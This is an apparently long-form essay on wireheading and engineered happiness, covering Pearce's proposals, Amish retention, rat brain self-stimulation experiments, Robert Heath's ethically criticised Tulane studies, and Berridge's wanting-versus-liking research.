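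The Amish, a Christian group in North America that restricts modern technology, come closest to a real case. According to Penn State, Amish women have an average of 6.1 children, compared with 1.5 for American women overall, and about 85% of people born Amish stay Amish. Only 154 outsiders joined over 70 or 80 years. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) puts the population at 421,200, doubling about every 20 years. At that rate, it would pass 100 million in about 160 years.

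Retention can change considerably within that time. *Key Decisions in the Lives of the Old Order Amish* (Greksa and Korbin, 2002) found that in one Ohio settlement, the share of adult children who left the church fell from about 30% of those born in 1928 to 5% of those born in 1967. Retention also varies between groups. MAP Ministry's *New research shows diversity among US Amish groups* reports that fewer than 6% of children from the more traditional families leave, compared with about half from the most progressive ones, whose lives already resemble their neighbours'. Small steps also occur within the church. According to Anabaptist World's *Tech-savvy Amish*, ministers preach against mobile phones and the internet but seldom do much to stop business owners from using them.

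Demographers disagree about whether large families become more common in the long run. Kolk, Cownden and Enquist (2014), in *Correlations in fertility across generations*, modelled populations in which children tend to resemble their parents in family size. Fertility rose over time, but it could stay low if new lifestyles that favour small families kept appearing quickly. That exception matters here because Graham and Turchin predict a steady supply of new temptations, so a refuser's daughter would have to turn down things that her mother never encountered.

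Galiani and Sosa's view in *Composition Beats Collapse* is closer to Miller's. In their model, groups with many children and high retention gain share until the total population grows again. Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, found in the historical record that where lifetime births per woman have fallen low, they have not rebounded. Their evidence covers only the generations so far, so it can't exclude a slow recovery led by groups that are still small.

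Refusers could also become a larger share of the population without growing in number. If accepters average one child per couple, refusers average 2.5, and 85% of refusers' children stay refusers, each refusing couple adds about 2.1 children to the next generation of refusers, barely enough to replace themselves. Selection is slow too, since four generations take roughly a century, and Miller himself says that technology for faking fitness tends to evolve much faster than our resistance to it.

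## The case for accepting engineered pleasure in a better form

Miller expects people who pursue artificial pleasure to leave fewer children than people who refuse it. Pearce agrees about wireheading, writing in HedWeb's *Hypermotivation* that it is not an evolutionarily stable strategy because selection doesn't favour animals that neglect their young. But he blames the neglect on one crude design, and thinks a better one would make people more active and affectionate. He thinks critics who cite the rat pressing its lever are condemning the wrong thing.

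### A higher range of moods

Pearce (1995), in *The Hedonistic Imperative*, expects that abolishing suffering in all sentient life will take about a thousand years. He wants to replace suffering with "gradients of bliss" rather than uniform ecstasy. Moods would still rise and fall with events, but even the lowest would feel wonderful by present standards. He would let people choose wireheading as one of very many options, but he doesn't recommend it.

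He starts from the hedonic treadmill, the tendency of people's moods to drift back to a set-point, so he doesn't expect better surroundings to make people happier for long. He told Philosophy Now, in *The End of Suffering*, that people with our genes would suffer even in a recreated Garden of Eden. He says boredom would eventually return even in virtual worlds that fulfil every wish. If he is right, feeds, games and even a perfect simulation would leave most of their users about as happy as before.

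Pearce would therefore raise the set-point, at first with drugs. He is encouraged by iproniazid, a tuberculosis drug of the early 1950s. After a few weeks on it, many patients at an American sanatorium became exceptionally happy, although most had not been depressed. He says the effect didn't fade, unlike that of recreational drugs. He regards such drugs as a stopgap until gene therapy can raise the set-point for good and parents can choose a high one for their children. He wants people to be like those who are hyperthymic, meaning consistently happy without being manic. The genetics look difficult, however. BLTC Research's 2026 essay, drafted by the AI model Claude, acknowledges that thousands of genetic variants each influence well-being only slightly.

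The psychologist Daniel Gilbert has objected that emotion is a compass, and that "a compass that is perpetually stuck on north is worthless". Pearce replies in BLTC's *Life in the Far North* that many people already have a compass stuck on south. They are always unhappy, but they can still steer towards less terrible days. Hyperthymic people have better and worse days too. Pearce concludes that behaviour depends on the difference between states, however high or low both are. David Hume similarly suggested in 1779 that thirsty or tired animals could feel a drop in pleasure instead of pain and still seek what they needed.

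In *Profile*, which describes a group inspired by Pearce, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander (2024) puts the idea into numbers. If ordinary moods run from −50 (despair) to +50 (ecstasy), Pearce wants them to run from +50 to +150. The next table applies this scale, with invented scores, to a woman who gets thirsty while working.

| | Ordinary range | Raised range | Constant maximum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
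| Absorbed in her work | 20 | 120 | 150 |
| Thirsty | −10 | 90 | 150 |
| After a drink | 20 | 120 | 150 |
| Gain from drinking | 30 | 30 | 0 |

In both the ordinary and the raised range, a drink improves her mood by 30 points, so she has the same reason to get up and can learn the same lesson about keeping a glass nearby. If her mood were always at its maximum, a drink could not improve it, so she might still work out that she needs water but would feel no urge to get it.

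The argument works only if a drop from 120 to 90 motivates a person as strongly as a drop from 20 to −10, which nobody has shown. Reducing Suffering's *Why organisms feel both suffering and happiness* suggests that people with a high set-point may already live on something close to gradients of bliss, except when they are in severe pain. This exception matters because severe pain often signals an injury that needs immediate attention.

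### What hedonism implies

Hedonism about well-being doesn't favour variation for its own sake. If only pleasure and pain count, a life spent entirely at 150 is better for the person living it than an equally long life that moves between 50 and 150. A hedonist can defend the lower, varied range only because it keeps people alive. If each year's pleasure is simply added up, one year at 150 followed by starvation totals 150, while forty years averaging 100 total 4,000.

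But that defence fails if machines feed and protect the user. Pearce accepts this, writing that self-neglect wouldn't be much of a problem in a fully automated civilisation and that people might in theory end up needing no dips in mood. For a hedonist, then, the better form of wireheading may only be a step towards the form most people find repellent.

Pearce (2019), in *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss*, gives a different reason for preferring the varied range. He says that having one's matter converted into "utilitronium", stuff that feels only intense bliss, appeals to almost no one, partly because the bliss intuitively "wouldn't be me". Raising the set-point keeps most of a person's values, memories and preferences. This seems to explain why the proposal appeals to people, but hedonism gives values and memories no weight of their own. *Lopsided Lives* (2017) points out that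 it gives none to knowledge or friendship either. People who care about knowledge and friendship therefore have a firmer reason than hedonists to insist on the varied range.

People also have less reason to refuse a raised set-point than to refuse the experience machine. A woman with a raised set-point could still write a real novel, be brave or cowardly, and have friends who exist, so Nozick's three reasons for staying out of the machine hardly apply to her. He might still object that her mood didn't fit the facts.

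Hedonism also leaves open who should promote whose pleasure, and by what means. Pearce's urgency comes from negative utilitarianism, the view that the main moral task is to reduce suffering. Someone could agree with him about what makes a life go well and still think governments should leave people's moods alone.

### An adjustable implant

In the student essay *Wireheading*, Jessica Taylor (2012) makes a case for electrodes, treating steady stimulation as another way to raise the set-point. A person with the implant would still enjoy a good meal and feel worse after stubbing a toe.

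Taylor argues that people already value pleasure for its own sake, since they eat sweets that give them nothing else. Doctors raise the moods of depressed people to normal, sometimes with electrodes. But "normal" is arbitrary, and a society of depressed cynics might dismiss our ordinary cheerfulness as false. Taylor asks why, if it is good to raise someone's mood from low to average, it would not be good to raise it from average to high. In *Wireheading, Hedons, Preferences*, Kaufman adds that we may look down on pleasure from drugs only because drugs tend to damage people's lives. If so, pleasure from a harmless source would deserve more respect.

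The sweets example shows that pleasure has some value, which Nozick never denied. The comparison with depression is stronger, but depression also stops people from doing nearly everything else they care about. Much of the benefit of treating it comes from regaining the ability to do those things, and a contented person has less to regain.

Taylor expects a safe, legal and cheap device to be popular, given how many people take drugs that are none of these. Current implants are neither cheap nor safe enough for healthy buyers. Taylor is also confident that few healthy users would become addicted, but bases this largely on the psychiatrist Robert Heath's remark that his patients, who were few and severely ill, stimulated themselves constantly only when depressed.

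### Starting with dying patients

*On Wireheading* (2025), a LessWrong post by the pseudonymous blogger Dave92F1 and the AI model Claude Sonnet 4, avoids the question of healthy buyers by suggesting that stimulation be offered to volunteers who are terminally ill, in severe pain that treatment hasn't relieved, and clear-headed enough to consent. The first volunteers would be patients who already need brain surgery, for example for a tumour, so that the electrodes would add less risk. Researchers would place electrodes in several reward regions, vary the current and record how the patients felt. They would also check whether the effect wore off, whether it clouded thinking, and whether patients preferred it to ordinary pain relief.

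Choosing these patients weakens several objections. Addiction matters much less to someone with six months to live. Even Nozick excluded people escaping torture from his argument. For these patients the alternative is opioids, which can cloud the mind, slow breathing and lose their effect. The post claims that roughly 40% of terminal cancer patients have inadequate pain control, but gives no source.

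The post is less persuasive when it argues that researchers should go ahead even if ethics boards object, on the grounds that informed adults can decide for themselves. People in agony are easy to pressure, which is a good reason to have someone independent check the offer. One commenter also worried that the current might make patients desperate to press the button while their pain continued unchanged. Asking patients whether they still hurt might not reveal this, since a desperate patient could say whatever would keep the current on.

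A successful trial would be a strong reason to offer stimulation to other dying people, but much weaker evidence about whether a healthy thirty-year-old should want it for the next fifty years.

### Jo Cameron

Some people already live with very little suffering. The best-known is Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman who at 66 needed nothing stronger than paracetamol after a hand operation that is normally painful. Habib, Okorokov and colleagues (2019) describe her DNA in *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient with high anandamide*. She has a common variant that weakens FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down anandamide. The body makes anandamide itself, and it acts on the same receptors as cannabis. She also lacks a stretch of DNA in a neighbouring gene, which the researchers named *FAAH-OUT*. Her blood contained about 70% more anandamide than the blood of four other people.

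At 70, she scored zero on questionnaires for anxiety and depression. The researchers described her as talkative, happy and optimistic, and she said she had not panicked even in a recent road accident. According to Alexander, she taught children with special needs and was known for her patience. She has married twice, gets on well with her two children, goes to protests and cries at sad films.

Her condition has also harmed her. Habib and colleagues report that she often smelled her own flesh burning before she noticed an injury. Her hip had degenerated severely without hurting, and she frequently forgets words mid-sentence. *No Pain, FAAH-OUT* reports that when she broke her arm as a child, nobody knew until her mother saw it hanging strangely. Alexander writes that most people with the purest forms of pain insensitivity die in childhood, typically from injuries they fail to notice.

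Cameron's life is good evidence that someone can work, love and hold political opinions with almost no anxiety or depression. It is weaker evidence for Pearce's full proposal, partly because she is a single case. Her zero on a depression questionnaire also means that she has no symptoms, but it doesn't show that her ordinary days feel better than other people's best ones.

The genetic explanation is uncertain too. Mikaeili, Habib and colleagues (2023) looked for the mechanism in a follow-up study, *Molecular basis of FAAH-OUT-associated human pain insensitivity*. Medical Xpress (2023) reported that the altered genes included one linked to mood and another that helps regulate the body's opioids. But Alexander mentions a Twitter user who searched UK Biobank, a large health database, and found a few people with the same pattern of variants and no unusual resistance to pain.

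The Far Out Initiative, the group that Alexander profiled, set out in 2023 to reproduce Cameron's biology in other people and in farm animals. *An Update* (2026) explains why the group has since dropped the plan. A Pfizer drug that blocks FAAH had raised anandamide about tenfold without relieving arthritis pain. Cameron's genes had also shaped her brain from the start of its development, which no treatment in adulthood could recreate. The group concluded that its old approach would have sedated people instead of helping them flourish. Cameron's case shows that her temperament is possible, but nobody yet knows how to produce it in an adult.

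### Motivation and warning signals

Pearce and Taylor both argue that people who already felt wonderful would not necessarily stop doing things, because high spirits usually make people more active. Depressed people struggle to get out of bed, while people with hypomania, a mild form of mania, tend to be energetic and creative. Pearce adds that raising dopamine makes animals explore more and find more things worth pursuing.

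Hypomania also leads to rash decisions, and Pearce admits that nobody knows how to stop extreme happiness from turning into psychotic mania. In *Wirehead Hedonism*, he also says that dopamine may chiefly produce a sense of urgency, while opioids acting on another brain region produce contented bliss. Evidence that dopamine makes people energetic is therefore weak evidence about how engineered pleasure would affect them. A good design would have to increase both wanting and liking. The existence of hyperthymic people suggests that this is possible, but doesn't show how to do it.

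Warning signals are harder to replace. Pearce points out that robots can avoid damage, presumably without feeling pain. He suggests connecting the nerves that detect injury to brain cells that produce less bliss than those around them, so that a burn would reduce ecstasy to a milder pleasure. Cameron's burns show the risk that people may ignore a signal too gentle to hurt, and respond only when they smell smoke.

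The Far Out Initiative now has a more modest aim. It plans to use focused ultrasound to calm the brain circuits behind chronic anxiety, pain and despair while preserving responses to real threats. Someone treated this way would probably notice a failing hip sooner than Cameron did. But a broken leg would still hurt, so the treatment would not achieve everything Pearce wants.

### Contentment with bad conditions

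On Pearce's theory, a man whose worst days felt marvellous would still leave an employer who cheated him, because a fair job would feel better by the same margin as it does now. But people often leave because they can't stand a situation any longer. He might never reach that point, and so might put up with the cheating indefinitely.

Pearce replies that misery does more than happiness to keep people in their place. He says that drugs like Prozac raise the social rank of animals given them, and that depression goes with submission. Cameron's protests fit this picture, and so, less comfortably, does her return to work the day after the funeral of her first husband, who had killed himself. She told an interviewer that horrible things happen and people have to cope with them. Many people would envy her resilience, but some would feel that a death ought to hurt more. Pearce doesn't think happiness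 has to be appropriate to anything, provided it harms nobody else. Taylor is more accepting of grief and would let users switch the implant off.

People might also become content with a badly chosen level. Pearce predicts that anyone who tries both kinds of life will choose the happier one, and that the choice will bring "a lifetime's freedom from second thoughts". Yet he also says that patients in euphoric mania can't see that anything is wrong, because everything feels right. If so, we can't judge from users' satisfaction whether engineers have produced a healthy temperament or a disorder. Someone else would have to check whether users keep their friends, admit mistakes and notice when other people are suffering.

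### Who sets the level?

Taylor would leave the setting mostly to the user. Users would adjust the current by remote control, from zero to a maximum, so they could turn it off before a sad film. Regulators would cap the maximum only if higher settings were very dangerous, and cautious users could choose a lower maximum for themselves. To prevent gradual escalation, anyone who wanted a higher maximum might first have to live without the device for a while, so that they made the decision in their original state of mind, or as close to it as withdrawal allowed.

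The waiting period is a good answer to the argument that people accept engineered pleasure by small steps, because it puts an unpleasant gap between the steps. It doesn't help if somebody else controls the supply, because a ruler could get obedience by threatening to cut people off. Pearce thinks rulers would gain little from a population hooked on pleasure, since in his view nobody is more rebellious than an addict without a fix, but he also says that dependence becomes a problem when the supply might fail.

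A genetic set-point would remove that threat because nobody else could switch it off, but the person born with it couldn't adjust it either. Parents would choose the level before their child was born, probably from options that companies sold them. Pearce expects drug and biotechnology companies to drive the change for profit, perhaps by persuading doctors to recognise a "hypo-hedonic disorder" that would cover another 30 to 40 per cent of the population. He welcomes this because he thinks those people are unwell. Someone who doubts that they are unwell would see this as companies redefining health to sell a treatment.

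Pearce insists that nobody will be forced to be happy, but he also writes that parents who refuse gene therapy for a child likely to grow up depressed "may be open to accusations of child-abuse". Parents facing that accusation would not feel free to refuse.

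## What animals and patients did with a switch to their own brains

Much of the argument about wireheading draws on a few experiments in self-stimulation, in which an animal or person operates a switch that sends current into its own brain. Critics cite rats that supposedly pressed a lever until they died, and Taylor's case for an implant relies on a remark about Robert Heath's patients.

### The misplaced electrode

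In 1953, the psychologist James Olds began a series of experiments at McGill University in Montreal, intending to put electrodes into a part of the rat's midbrain that helps control sleep. According to *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain* (Norgren, 2015), a graduate student named Peter Milner taught Olds the surgery, and in Olds's first rat the electrode ended up much too far forward. The rat died before they finished testing it, and they couldn't recover its brain, so they knew the electrode's position only from an X-ray.

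Olds (1956) put the rat in a large box and gave its brain a mild shock whenever it went to one corner, and it kept going back there. The next day he drew it to a different corner within five minutes by giving it a shock for each step toward that corner. Later he kept food from it for 24 hours and put it on a T-shaped platform with mash in both arms. The current came on halfway along the right arm. The rat learned to go to that point and always stopped there without going on to the food.

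Other scientists had already stimulated the same parts of the brain without discovering this. Norgren mentions Erna and Frederic Gibbs, who tested more than 400 sites in the brains of cats in the 1930s and found three where the current made the cats purr. Rats later pressed fastest for current in the same area. Norgren, who studied under Olds, thinks Olds noticed the effect because he had trained in the psychology of learning, while the others were physiologists looking for something else.

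By the time they published *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (1954), Olds and Milner had moved on to a box with a lever that let the rat stimulate its own brain. Milner built the box because the laboratory didn't own one. The first rat took two to five minutes to learn what the lever did, and then pressed it about once every five seconds. When the experimenter turned off the current after half an hour, the rat pressed about seven more times and went to sleep. Each time they repeated the test, a single shock from the experimenter started it pressing again.

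This rat gave up far more easily than the addict in Niven's stories. Its interest in the lever seemed to depend on having just received some current, although later experiments complicated that explanation.

### How much rats pressed, and where

Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, described a box with a pedal under its only opening, so that a rat stepped on the pedal whenever it looked out. The rat got no reward for pressing other than the brain stimulation, which came only when the rat pressed. Olds could therefore compare the pressing with what rats did when the pedal had no effect.

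| Effect of the pedal | Presses |
| --- | --- |
| None, first hour | About 25 |
| None, later hours | About 5 an hour or fewer |
| Rewarding current | 200 or more in the first hour |
| Punishing current | 2 or 3 in the whole test |

Each press gave the rat at most half a second of current, and it had to let go and press again to get more. A rat would have had to press at least 120 times to get a full minute of current, which partly explains some of the very high press counts in this literature.

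The electrode's position determined whether the current acted as a reward or a punishment. In an early experiment, researchers put 76 electrodes into rats' brains more or less at random. At 36 of the sites, rats stimulated themselves repeatedly. At 11 they avoided the current, and at the other 29 they neither sought nor avoided it. The rewarding sites also differed greatly in strength. Rats pressed up to 7,000 times an hour for current in one part of the midbrain, often about 5,000 times at the back of the hypothalamus (a small region at the base of the brain that helps control hunger and sex), and about 200 times near the front of the forebrain.

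A stronger current could also make a site less attractive. In the middle of the hypothalamus, punishing areas lie among rewarding ones. Turning up the current spread it into the punishing areas, and the rats pressed less for a while. Electrodes like these affected cells at least half a millimetre away, so a reliable wire for people would need to be placed very precisely.

Olds at first worried that the pressing might be a compulsion brought on by a small, closed box, so he made rats run through a maze to reach the pedal. Their first run took over 100 seconds on average on the first day, and about 50, 30 and 12 seconds on the next three days. They had received no current before the first run each day, so they must have remembered it and gone to get it. This is better evidence than the pressing that rats wanted the current. It also suggests that the first rat may still have wanted the current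 even though it went to sleep whenever the current stopped.

Olds also measured how much pain a rat would accept for brain stimulation. The rat could press one lever three times, then had to cross an electrified grid to press another three times. Olds raised the shock until the rat refused to cross. Well-fed rats endured far more pain for stimulation than rats that had gone 24 hours without food endured to eat. Olds judged that the drive for stimulation was, in some cases, at least twice as strong as hunger.

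The rats' bodily needs changed how much they pressed. With electrodes at some sites, rats pressed more when hungry. One rat, at a particular weak current, pressed about three times as often when hungry as when full. A castrated rat with an electrode in another region pressed only while injections gave it enough testosterone. Among 16 rats, those that pressed more when hungry tended to press less after testosterone, and vice versa. Olds concluded that the current was reaching separate reward systems for food, sex and other needs. If he was right, it is misleading to speak of a single "pleasure centre", and two people with wires a millimetre apart might want quite different things from the stimulation.

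Bursten and Delgado (1958) reported in *Positive reinforcement induced by intracerebral stimulation in the monkey* that current in the brain could act as a reward for monkeys, as it had for rats. Researchers at first took the pressing as a sign of pleasure, but reviews such as *Seeking motivation and reward* now question that interpretation.

### Did the rats press until they died?

Olds gave many of his rats an hour a day with a switch that stimulated their brains, and they kept pressing it at the same rate for as many days or months as he tested them. One pressed daily for eight months.

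Olds also left rats with the pedal for 24 or 48 hours at a stretch. Those with electrodes in the hypothalamus kept pressing "as long as physiological endurance permitted". A typical one pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and started again at the same rate. Rats with electrodes in the forebrain slowed down much sooner. One that pressed 1,000 times when given an hour a day pressed only 1,000 times when given the whole day. Stimulating the forebrain therefore led to something like fullness, but Olds found no sign of this with the hypothalamus.

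The claim that rats starve themselves for brain stimulation comes from experiments that limited when they could eat. In *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation*, Routtenberg and Lindy (1965) used hungry rats that could get food only during a short daily session, when they could press one bar for food or another for stimulation. Some spent so much of the session pressing for stimulation that they didn't eat enough to live.

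The experiment shows that rats can choose the current over food even when they badly need to eat. But the short session caused much of the harm, because a rat that spent it pressing for current couldn't make up the meal later. In 1964, Elliot Valenstein and Bernard Beer gave rats continuous access to both food and current. The rats kept eating and sleeping and held their weight, although they still pressed for current a great deal.

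A person with a wire and a full refrigerator would be closer to the rats that could eat at any time, so starvation is less likely than Niven's readers might think. The short session still resembles some parts of human life, such as a daughter's bedtime story, which her father can't put off until midnight as he could a meal. If the current affected him as it affected those rats, he would probably stay fed but miss the things that happen only at certain times.

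### The patients with buttons

Robert Heath founded the department of psychiatry and neurology at Tulane University in New Orleans in 1949 and began implanting electrodes in patients the next year. He suspected that people with schizophrenia were ill because they couldn't feel pleasure, and he hoped to supply it by stimulating the septal area, a region deep in the front of the brain. Most of his patients came from the back wards of state mental hospitals.

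Two patients received devices for stimulating their own brains, and Heath described the results in 1963 in *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*. One had narcolepsy, which makes people fall asleep without warning. According to Delgado's *Toward a Psychocivilized Society* (1969), this patient carried a small stimulator for seventeen weeks, and a counter recorded how often he pressed the button for each brain site. He used the septal button most. He said it made him feel "good", as if he were building up to an orgasm, but he never reached one and often felt impatient and anxious. He also stayed awake much better with it. The other patient had epilepsy and also enjoyed the septal button, which often gave him sexual thoughts.

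Heath concluded that patients would press often for reasons other than pleasure, and the case of the man with narcolepsy makes this plausible. The current relieved his illness, which gave him a medical reason to press, and he may also have been trying to finish something that the current only started. A count of presses doesn't distinguish between these reasons and pleasure. Counts from rats have the same limitation, and the rats couldn't explain why they pressed.

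Another report came from Tulane that year. Heath's group put electrodes into eight brain structures of a 35-year-old man, whom they called "clearly nonnormal", and gave him a lever and a button. The researchers kept changing which electrode each control operated and how strong the current was, much as others had done with animals. Koivuniemi and Otto (2014), in *When “altering brain function” becomes “mind control”*, point out that the report never states that he agreed to the experiment or understood its purpose. They treat the experiment as a clear case of mind control, by which they mean deliberately changing someone's behaviour through brain stimulation without their consent.

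### Patient B-19

Heath's best-known subject was a 24-year-old man he called B-19, who was in police custody for possessing marijuana when he agreed to take part. He had epilepsy, used many different drugs, and had repeatedly been in hospital for suicidal depression. He was also gay, and the experiment aimed to change that. proto.life's *The Shocking Thing About the Brain* (2018) quotes Heath on "the possibility of altering" the man's orientation by stimulating pleasure sites. According to Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants*, Heath had implanted the electrodes for other reasons and thought of this use afterwards.

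For limited periods, B-19 had a device with which he could stimulate several regions of his own brain, and he soon concentrated on the septal area. Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality* quotes Heath's figures of 900, 1,200 and 1,500 presses in three separate three-hour sessions, or 300 to 500 an hour. One of Olds's rats, with an electrode just below the septal area, pressed about 750 times an hour, about 1.5 times B-19's highest rate.

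B-19 protested each time Heath's staff took the unit away. He reported pleasure, alertness, goodwill and sexual arousal. In *Septal stimulation for the initiation of heterosexual behavior in a homosexual male*, Moan and Heath (1972) describe showing him a pornographic film of a man and a woman, which had repelled him before the stimulation and now aroused him. Heath then hired a 21-year-old prostitute to have sex with him in the laboratory while the equipment recorded his brain activity.

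Heath called the experiment a success and said that B-19 then had a ten-month affair with a married woman. A later review of his work cast doubt on this. Even what happened in the laboratory proves little about B-19's orientation. The psychiatrist Gregory Berns said that B-19 could probably have had sex with anything in front of him while receiving septal stimulation.

In *Brain Control* (1973), the neuropsychologist Valenstein criticised Heath, Delgado and others for sloppy research and exaggerated results. He later accused Heath of a "lack of controls" and of reading what he wanted into the data. A control here would have been a similar patient who spent as many hours with the staff, watched the same film and met the same woman, but received no current. Without one, nobody can tell how much of the change in B-19 came from the electrodes and how much from the attention, the expectations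 of everyone in the room, or his wish to please the doctor in charge of him.

The criticism weakens the claim about orientation more than the claim about pressing. B-19 had a choice of sites and kept returning to one, which is a comparison of sorts, and his protests are hard to explain if the button did nothing for him. But he was suicidal, the button lifted his mood, and other people controlled when he could use it. Many patients would object if someone took away a treatment that worked, so his protests don't show that he had become attached to pleasure for its own sake.

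### What was wrong with the Tulane work

In 1952 Heath told a symposium in New Orleans that 13 of 19 patients with schizophrenia had improved after he stimulated their septal areas. His colleagues objected that he had no adequate control group and might not have put the electrodes in the right places. Carl Elliott, reviewing a biography of Heath for The New York Review of Books, writes that two patients in that study died of brain abscesses after the operation and others had seizures and infections. Elliott says Heath's group went on to give LSD and mescaline to patients with schizophrenia who had electrodes in their brains, to provoke psychosis and record it.

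For nearly twenty years, hardly anyone publicly criticized Heath's work. Baumeister (2000), in *The Tulane electrical brain stimulation program*, found that newspapers and professional journals praised it, with rare exceptions, until the early 1970s. In 1972, protesters met Heath outside a conference with signs reading "Stop the Mind Control", and a Senate subcommittee summoned him the following year.

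Heath's biographer, Lone Frank, told History News Network in *Was a Tulane Psychiatrist Described by Some as a Monster a Victim* that she thinks people have judged him unfairly by the standards of a later time. She added that other psychiatrists of the period tried to change gay men with painful shocks to the genitals. That puts the B-19 experiment in context, but it is a weaker defence of Heath's earlier work. His colleagues told him in 1952 what was wrong with his methods, and two deaths were cause for a surgeon to worry even by the standards of the time.

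Elliott's deeper objection is to what Heath thought needed treatment. B-19 had grown up with a father who despised him, and the armed forces had discharged him after a month for "homosexual tendencies". Much of his misery plausibly came from how other people treated gay men, but Heath tried to remove it by changing B-19. Pearce's critics worry that engineered happiness would make people put up with bad conditions. Heath went further by using engineered pleasure to try to make B-19 fit them.

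This history also affects how much we can learn from the results. A man in custody can't easily refuse an experiment or tell the experimenter that it has failed. We also can't assume that patients judged their doctors independently while the current was on. Delgado described a 36-year-old woman with epilepsy who behaved properly in interviews before and after stimulation, but during it giggled, flirted and said she wanted to marry her therapist. If current can have that effect, a patient's praise for the treatment or the person giving it is partly a product of the treatment.

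### A pain implant used all day

The clearest human case of compulsive use came from ordinary treatment for chronic pain. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) described a 48-year-old woman whose surgeons had implanted an electrode in the right side of her thalamus, which relays sensations to the rest of the brain. According to *The Erotic Button*, a retelling of the case, she had an injured disc in her back, depended on methadone to function, and had abused alcohol in the past.

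Soon after the operation she noticed that the current also produced erotic sensations. She could increase them by leaving the stimulator on at 75% of its maximum and adding short bursts at full strength. Stimulating herself this way caused several episodes of abnormally fast heartbeat, but not orgasm. Portenoy and colleagues found that during stimulation the left side of her body grew weak and numb and her verbal abilities declined.

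At her worst, the patient stimulated herself all day. She neglected washing and her family commitments, developed a sore on the fingertip she used to turn the dial, and often tampered with the device to increase the current. In the two years before the report, she had frequent anxiety attacks and did almost nothing besides stimulate herself.

At times she begged her family to limit her access to the stimulator, but each time, after a short break, she demanded it back. Her pleas show that she didn't endorse the habit, at least when she could step back from it, although her hours of use alone would suggest that she had accepted the wire more completely than anyone else on record. A family trying to respect her wishes would have had to choose between her requests to limit access and her demands to restore it.

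Pain relief can't fully explain her behaviour either. *The Erotic Button* says that the implant stopped controlling her pain after a few months, but she kept using it more. This counts against Taylor's hope that people would use stimulation heavily only when they had suffering to relieve. Portenoy and colleagues concluded that the case showed that people could become addicted to deep brain stimulation.

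### From five patients to healthy people

The cases described so far involve five people: the two patients of 1963, the man with the lever and the button, B-19, and the woman with the pain implant. Heath also sent some other patients home with portable stimulators, and Delgado mentions mental patients who used such devices to treat their own depression, but there are no comparable records of how often the people in either group pressed the button. The five cases are enough to show that a person can use a brain stimulator compulsively, but not how common this would be, partly because doctors have little reason to report on a patient who used the stimulator as directed.

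Delgado summarised results from a larger group, which give a better idea of how often electrical brain stimulation feels wonderful. The 65 patients had schizophrenia or Parkinson's disease and a total of 643 electrode contacts, mostly in the front part of the brain.

| Patients' response | Number of contacts |
| --- | --- |
| Relaxed, at ease, sometimes a little sleepy | 360 |
| In a good mood, with slight euphoria | 31 |
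| Laughed aloud and wanted more | 8 |
| Sometimes pleasure, sometimes displeasure | 38 |
| "Orgasm", then no wish for more for a while | 3 |
| Anxiety, sadness, fear or outbursts | About 200 |

Strong euphoria came from only 8 contacts, little more than 1% of the total, while nearly a third produced something unpleasant. Unlike the woman with the pain implant, the patients who responded with "orgasm" were satisfied afterwards and stopped wanting the current for a time. An electrode somewhere in the front of the brain doesn't usually make someone a wirehead. But the doctors hadn't set out to find the most pleasurable spot in each brain, and an engineer who did might find better ones.

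All these people were ill before their operations. The current helped the man with narcolepsy stay awake and gave B-19, who thought of suicide every day, some relief. Healthy people would have less to gain and usually more to lose. B-19 and the woman in pain had also abused drugs or alcohol, and someone without that history might find it easier to stop using the switch. None of the patients had asked for an operation to feel pleasure, so their cases provide no evidence on whether a healthy person would agree to have the wire fitted.

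The rats pressed even though they weren't ill, so it's unlikely that only sick brains respond this way. But most of them lived in a laboratory and received the current in a bare box with little else to do. Healthy people with jobs, friends and children would have more to do than the rats and less need for relief than the patients. Both differences suggest that they would press less, though we can't tell how much less from the animal work or the patient reports.

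## Whether the stimulation gave pleasure or craving

Until the late 1980s, most neuroscientists thought dopamine produced pleasure, so they assumed that a rat working for brain stimulation that released dopamine was enjoying it. Kent Berridge, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, believed this too until his own experiments contradicted it.

### Licking lips and looking for food

A baby who tastes something sweet relaxes and licks its lips. If the taste is bitter, the baby gapes, shakes its head and flails its arms. Apes, monkeys and rats make some of the same movements, and Berridge's laboratory used them to measure liking. The researchers put a sweet solution directly into a rat's mouth, so the rat didn't have to want it or do anything to get it. They judged wanting separately, by whether the rat would look for food, eat it or work for it.

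Rats on a drug that blocked dopamine licked their lips as much as before. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, Berridge (2018) recalls being disappointed by this result, because the rats should have licked less if dopamine produced pleasure. The researchers then used a poison that destroys dopamine fibres. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes rats that had lost 98 to 99% of the dopamine in the nucleus accumbens and a neighbouring region. These rats never ate, drank or pursued any other reward of their own accord, but they licked their lips normally when the sweet solution reached their mouths.

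The licking might have been just a reflex that survived the damage, but two other results make this less likely. The rats could still learn to dislike a sweet taste, and they gaped at it afterwards. A drug that acts on other brain chemicals also made them like a different sweet taste more.

| Change to dopamine | Wanting | Liking for a sweet taste |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A drug blocks it | Animals gradually stop pursuing rewards | Unchanged |
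| A poison destroys nearly all of it | Gone | Unchanged |
| An electrode releases more of it | Intense urge to eat | Unchanged |

Smaller losses of dopamine often make animals work less hard for a reward, without making them eat less of it once they have it. The urge that extra dopamine produces comes in bursts rather than constantly. When researchers injected amphetamine into a rat's nucleus accumbens, dopamine stayed high for an hour, but the rat worked hardest when it met a cue it had learned to associate with the reward. Each burst of effort faded within about a minute of the cue's disappearance.

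Researchers have even made rats want something painful. A rat that touches an electrified rod normally avoids it after one or two shocks. Robinson and Berridge describe rats that received stimulation in the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, whenever they encountered the rod. These rats hovered over it, touched it repeatedly, and climbed a barrier to reach it. Nothing suggests that the shocks had become pleasant, so the number of touches alone would have been a misleading measure of pleasure.

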